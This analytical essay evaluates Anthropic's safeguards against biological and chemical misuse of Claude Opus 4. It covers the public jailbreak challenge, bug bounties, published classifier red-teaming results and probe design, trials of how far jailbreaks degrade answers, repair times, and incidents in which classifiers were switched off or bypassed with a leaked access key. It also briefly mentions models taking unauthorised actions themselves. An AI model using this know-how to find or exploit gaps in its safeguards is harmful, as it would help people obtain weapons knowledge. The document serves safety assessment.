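Even within biology, Anthropic tried to prevent only the worst misuse. Kaplan told Perrigo that some bioweapons might kill people without causing a pandemic, and that the company was not trying to block every such misuse: "We're trying to really narrowly target the most pernicious." Anthropic did not intend the launch measures to stop jailbreaks that work on only a few questions, or to withhold single facts that are easy to find elsewhere.

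Anthropic keeps the filters narrow mainly because legitimate users, such as biologists, would find a heavily filtered Claude less useful than its rivals. The company also thinks narrow filters improve security, because fewer people have a reason to look for ways around them if they block few legitimate uses, and those who need blocked material for their work can apply for an exemption.

### Who checks the argument

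Outsiders cannot properly assess Anthropic's claim to have found the most likely paths to harm, because it has not published its detailed threat models. The policy requires a "compelling case" that the company has mapped the threats well enough. Anthropic's only response to that requirement in the public Safeguards Report is that the details are "internal only". It explained elsewhere that publishing them might encourage misuse. That is a good reason to keep them from the public, but not from independent experts who agree to confidentiality.

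Anthropic moved some way towards such a check when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. It called the Safeguards Report a "proto-Risk Report" and promised regular Risk Reports. In certain circumstances, outside reviewers would see these reports with few or no redactions and publish their assessment. Anthropic's models did not yet require such a review, but the company was running trials of the process.

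In May 2025 Anthropic interpreted the standard, judged whether it had met it, and could also change it. On the day of the launch, the journalist Garrison Lovely accused the company of dropping a promise. Lovely (2025) pointed out in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* that the first version of the policy had committed Anthropic to defining ASL-4, the next level of safeguards, by the time it reached ASL-3. The version in force at the launch did not contain the full definition.

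An Anthropic spokesperson told Lovely that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed what the levels meant. The company later added that its current policy did set capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely replied that the original promise also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests that show when a model is approaching the next level, and that these were missing.

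Anthropic dropped the commitment in March 2025, less than two months before the launch, according to the changelog in its current policy. Anthropic says that dangerous capabilities do not fall neatly into levels, so defining the next level's tests in advance would add needless complexity. It promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

That explanation is reasonable, and the change doesn't affect whether the classifiers can stop a novice. It matters more for another condition of the release, which is that Opus 4 should not need ASL-4. Anthropic ruled out that need without the advance tests it had once promised. The spokesperson disputed that the company could change the policy at any time, because the board must approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to hold itself accountable. This makes casual changes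 harder, but the process is still internal.

### How the bar moved in 2026

Anthropic's leaders have consistently described adequate protection as less than perfect. Kaplan told Perrigo that he did not want to claim the system was perfect, only that the company had made jailbreaking "very, very difficult". In his January 2026 essay, The Adolescence of Technology, Dario Amodei wrote that all models can be jailbroken and presented the classifiers as a second line of defence. He said they account for close to 5% of the total cost of running some models. He considered this worth paying but worried that competitors could save money by doing without them.

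A month later, Anthropic judged that it had put the ASL-3 safeguards in place on its own and at "reasonable costs". This supports its argument that the measures it chose were proportionate, but also makes it harder to argue that somewhat stronger ones would have cost too much.

In version 3.4 of its policy, which took effect in July 2026, Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve on" its 2025 ASL-3 protections, with classifiers at least as robust as the first ones. The corresponding threshold no longer mentions radiological or nuclear weapons and covers only chemical and biological ones.

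The new policy also recommends an outcome-based standard for the whole industry. A developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm by using or stealing its models. This is closer to the old "highly unlikely" criterion than to "significant obstacles". Anthropic expects to meet the standard continuously but says it cannot guarantee this because attackers keep adapting.

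The filters have also become broader. Kaplan defended narrow targeting in 2025, but Anthropic gave Claude Fable 5 deliberately broad biology filters in June 2026. In its July policy, Anthropic promises that models that could stand in for scarce weapons experts will have protections at least as strong as ASL-3 across a wider set of uses. Broader filters leave fewer gaps but interrupt more legitimate work. They also weaken Anthropic's earlier argument that few people would have a reason to look for jailbreaks.

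On 30 November 2026, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. In the essay quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), he wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The original policy was meant to hold back models in this way when filters were too weak.

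The pause concerns models much more capable than Opus 4, so it does not show that the 2025 safeguards were inadequate for that model. The quoted passage also does not specify whether the classifiers fell short on biological misuse, cyberattacks or both. CyberScoop's coverage emphasises hacking, but much of it concerns models taking unauthorised actions themselves, which is a different problem from people misusing them.

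## Whether universal jailbreaks proved rare, weak and quick to repair

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it expected that people would rarely find universal jailbreaks, that answers obtained through them would usually be worse than an unguarded model's, and that it could fix each jailbreak soon after learning of it. Some test results supported each expectation at launch, and more evidence followed in 2026.

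### The public challenge

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by constitutional classifiers. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons, and they could see whether each answer passed an automatic grader. Anthropic counted 339 people who passed the first question. Together they spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge and held more than 300,000 chats.

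Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did in the last two days, and Anthropic estimates that each needed at least 33 hours, and an average of 50. Anthropic judged only one of the four jailbreaks to be universal. It called another borderline, partly because the attacker had to change the method for some questions. Two other participants passed seven questions.

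Even a good jailbreak took work to reuse. People who had answered seven questions needed at least three more hours to answer the last one. On the sixth question, they needed at least 40 rounds of feedback from the grader, and a real attacker would not have that feedback. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but in normal service it could have repaired them as attacks came in.

These are good reasons to think that few novices could find such a jailbreak themselves. They are less relevant to Anthropic's main worry, a jailbreak that anyone can look up. Four of the 339 people succeeded, or about 1.2%, but any one of them could make the method available to everyone by posting it online.

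### The classifiers Anthropic released

The challenge tested different classifiers from the ones deployed with Opus 4. The deployed classifiers were smaller and tuned to block fewer harmless requests, and Anthropic acknowledged that these changes might make them less robust.

Anthropic compared the release candidate with its earlier system by replaying attacks from its first bug bounty. It used only attacks that had extracted at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The earlier system, which had withstood thousands of hours of human attack, blocked 93.1% of them. The release candidate blocked 98.3%, so about a quarter as many got through. In another test, Anthropic applied known jailbreak methods to 25 harmful biology questions to produce 10,000 prompts, and the release candidate blocked 99.7% of them.

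The smaller classifiers did better in tests on known attacks, but those tests, like the automated ones in the January 2025 paper, used fixed prompts. Cunningham and colleagues later warned that developers who rely only on synthetic tests may overfit their defences to a limited set of cases.

Anthropic also checked how much dangerous biology the classifiers covered. The classifiers blocked every prompt or answer from an internal trial of attack planning, but only 72.3% of those from a virology troubleshooting test and 64.6% of those from WMDP, a set of questions about hazardous knowledge. These two public tests leave out the most dangerous questions, so the lower figures are not necessarily failures.

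The best evidence from before the launch came from attacks on classifiers close to the final ones. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* invited researchers to look for universal jailbreaks in an updated system that the company had not yet deployed. Rewards ran from $1,500 to $26,000, and Anthropic calculated that the top reward would pay a skilled attacker $520 an hour for 50 hours' work. By launch day, participants had found one universal jailbreak. An Anthropic spokesperson told Perrigo that the company had patched it and paid the finder $25,000.

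The updated system had at least one universal jailbreak. The discovery of only one is consistent with such jailbreaks being rare, but Anthropic's public report does not include the hours that attackers spent on this programme, so outsiders cannot calculate a rate of discovery.

### What attackers found later

Cunningham and colleagues published much larger numbers in January 2026. Attackers sent 695,000 queries to a system the researchers call "last-generation", which had one classifier for prompts and another for answers. They found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got more than five of eight questions answered at half the detail of an unguarded model. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions, and the attackers who found those four reported spending 27 hours on average.

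Cunningham and colleagues tested a system with the same design as the Opus 4 launch system, and their paper includes a refusal rate from the launch system's first week in production. But they do not say that the two are the same system, and the one they tested guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7. They argue that the guarded model makes little difference because robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. The result is therefore fair evidence about this type of defence, but only indirect evidence about the protection Opus 4 had in May 2025.

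Vulnerabilities look very rare at one per 53,000 queries, but less so at one per 27 hours, which is less than a working week. Finding one takes far more effort than copying a jailbreak from a website, which Anthropic had promised to put an end to, but a determined and skilled person could do it.

The researchers then rebuilt the system around an "exchange classifier", which reads each answer together with the conversation that led to it, making disguised answers easier to catch. Attackers found two high-risk vulnerabilities in it. Only one worked on all eight questions, and it took 100 hours to find. The new classifier needed 50% more compute, so the researchers next put a smaller one in front of it that screened all traffic and passed on about a tenth.

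In the final version, a linear probe replaces the small classifier. A probe is a simple formula that uses the guarded model's internal activity to score how harmful an exchange looks. The model computes that activity anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. The probe sends about 5.5% of exchanges to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system blocks or allows them based on a weighted combination of the two scores.

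With the standard penalty, a probe would learn to be suspicious of harmless openings because some harmful answers begin the same way. To avoid this, Cunningham and colleagues average the score over 16 tokens and then weight the penalty at each position t:

loss = Σ wₜ · L_BCE(y, σ(zₜ)), where wₜ = exp(zₜ/τ) / Σ exp(zₛ/τ)

In this formula, zₜ is the averaged score, σ converts it to a probability, y is the label for the whole exchange, and the sum in the denominator runs over all positions s. The researchers set τ, which controls how sharply the weights differ, to 1. Suppose the opening of a harmful answer scores −3 and a later passage scores +3. Each position in the later passage then gets about 400 times (e⁶) the weight of each position in the opening, so the probe can rate the opening as harmless with almost no penalty. In a harmless exchange, a confident false alarm gets most of the weight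 and is penalized heavily.

| System tested | Model guarded | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Running cost compared with last generation | Refusals of real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
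| Probe and classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. The one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find, and no attack got answers to all eight questions, even at half detail. CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, treated this as progress but noted that attackers still found non-universal jailbreaks.

The fall in cost is clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain. At the last generation's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities. If discoveries come at random, testers would find one or none about 12% of the time even with no improvement. The campaigns also differed, because the researchers had replaced half of the questions and changed the rewards.

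A bounty also measures only what its participants can do. Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks in the system with two classifiers in sequence, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that government testers in both countries have found universal jailbreaks too. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) concluded that UK AISI is much better at finding new ones than Anthropic's other channels are.

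### How much a jailbreak weakens the model

A jailbreak that gets an answer past the classifiers can also make the answer worse, for example because the model spends effort on disguising it. If the answer is much worse, a novice might gain little even from a jailbreak that counts as universal.

Anthropic tested this directly in a trial with 24 people who had scientific or technical backgrounds but no experience in biology. They had up to 16 hours to write a detailed plan for acquiring an infectious virus, a task much like the one in the planning trial behind the ASL-3 decision. Eight had only internet search, eight also had a model without safeguards, and eight had a guarded model and a tool that applied a jailbreak developed by an expert attacker.

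The group with the jailbreak did about as well as the internet-only group, with no statistically significant difference. The group with the unguarded model did significantly better than both.

The first comparison is weak evidence. With eight people in each group, a trial has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one and a half standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one, so it could have missed moderate help from the jailbreak. The comparison with the unguarded model is more informative, because a gap that shows up in such small groups is probably large. It suggests that people using this jailbreak lost much of the benefit of having the model.

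Technical problems make even that result harder to interpret. The jailbreak group had trouble getting access to the model and the tool at first, so Anthropic gave them three days instead of two. The extra day probably helped them, but the interruptions may have hurt their performance. Anthropic calls the results preliminary and warns against assuming they apply to all jailbreaks.

The scores from the public challenge are limited evidence that jailbreaks were weak, because people moved on as soon as they passed, so the scores mostly show where attackers stopped trying. Passing answers usually contained fewer of the expected details than an unguarded model's. On one question they averaged 5.1 points against the unguarded model's 8.6, but the pass mark was 5. On the second question, passing answers averaged 4.8 points, slightly more than the unguarded model's 4.4.

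A later test avoids this problem. Cunningham and colleagues gave Opus 4 hard multiple-choice science questions, first normally and then in the form that two known attacks require. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other. Guessing among four options would score about 25%, so the first attack removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing and the second removed about half.

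The difference between the two attacks matters more than the average loss of ability, because an attacker with a choice would use the one that weakens the model less. Cunningham and colleagues draw the same conclusion and think attackers can probably develop jailbreaks that preserve more of the model's ability. They later added a small bonus to the bounty for answers with at least 75% of an unguarded model's detail, which rewards such jailbreaks. Even if a jailbreak weakens a new model, that model may still be more useful than an unguarded old one.

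### How quickly Anthropic can repair a jailbreak

Anthropic's standard repair for a reported jailbreak is to have a language model write many variations of it, then retrain the classifiers on them. To test this method, Anthropic split about 16,000 prompts from the red teaming behind the January 2025 paper into halves by date. Retraining on variations of the earlier half cut the success rate of the later half from 11% to 0.53%.

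This is encouraging because the classifiers blocked attacks later than those they had learned from. But both sets of attacks came from the same programme, whose participants refined their ideas over several weeks, so the later attacks may have resembled the earlier ones more than a new attacker's would.

The repair also raised the classifiers' false positive rate on the biology questions in a graduate-level test from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thought training on more examples of harmless advanced biology could probably reverse this increase. If it could not, each round of repairs would make the model less useful to biologists.

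Creating a new classifier takes 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it takes another hour or two, although deploying it can take days. Anthropic expected to fix many problems within one to ten days by adjusting the classifiers, but allowed weeks or months for attacks that exposed a basic design flaw. The exchange classifier appears to be one of these slower repairs, because the researchers designed it to deal with attacks that the old arrangement could not reliably catch.

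Nine months after the launch, Anthropic wrote in its *Risk Report* (2026) that it had fixed every jailbreak reported through the bounty or outside red teaming except the latest, which it was still working on. But it said the jailbreaks "took longer to remediate than we had hoped". It did not say how long the repairs took and promised to return to the subject in its next report.

Anthropic can repair only the jailbreaks it knows about. By February 2026 it had made searching past conversations for them a lower priority because the results were not "actionable enough". That left it more dependent on people reporting jailbreaks. By then it had raised the top reward in its bounty program to $45,000, and an average of more than 100 people a month were taking part.

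### One day in five to ten

Based on its views of how rare universal jailbreaks would be and how quickly they could be repaired, Anthropic forecast that effective, publicly known ones would be available on at most 10 to 20 percent of days.

At the upper end, that means 9 to 18 days in a 90-day project on which anyone could find a working jailbreak. If those days came at random and made up a tenth of the total, the chance of at least one in any 30 days would be about 96%. A novice who needs guidance for months does not need it every day, and could save up questions, ask them all when a jailbreak appeared, and go back to the laboratory with the answers.

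Saving up questions would not work perfectly, because beginners do not know in advance what will go wrong, and each new problem would mean waiting five to ten days on average for the next working jailbreak. Such delays would be a nuisance in a project that lasts months, but they would not stop it. If availability had been near the upper end of the forecast, protection would have depended mostly on jailbreaks degrading the answers and on Anthropic catching the people who used them. Anthropic said it would consider more burdensome remedies if jailbreaks proved far more available than it expected.

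The record so far is better than the forecast. In February 2026, Anthropic said it had not learned of any publicly known universal jailbreak since May 2025. Its contractors had found none in private forums either, though Anthropic admitted that they might not have gained access to the right ones.

Anthropic appears never to have published a measured share of days to compare with the forecast. "None that we know of" amounts to zero known days, which is fairly strong evidence about jailbreaks that anyone can find with an internet search. It is much weaker evidence about jailbreaks that people keep to themselves, which the forecast did not cover and the bounty shows exist.

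The forecast also did not account for a way around the classifiers that required no jailbreak. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its blocking classifiers had not run on any traffic on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 contractors, vetted by outside vendors, held around 133 million exchanges there. A setting meant for internal use had turned off the blocking and the logging.

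Anthropic later used a model to search the affected conversations, and staff read the 62 high-risk transcripts that had not come from its own teams or from deliberate red teaming. They found no clearly concerning misuse. The public could not use this opening, but Anthropic thought a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of the vendors.

Another incident on the same platforms shows how much quick repair depends on detection. A few contractors obtained an access key that let them use models outside their assigned work, including Claude Mythos Preview without its biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but by then the route had been open for several weeks.

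thezvi argues that someone who claims to have beaten the classifiers may well have gone around them rather than found a jailbreak. Anthropic itself said that finding the contractor gap made it more likely that there were similar problems it did not know about. It also revised its February assessment of the risk from its models, as The Next Web reports, from "very low" to "low".
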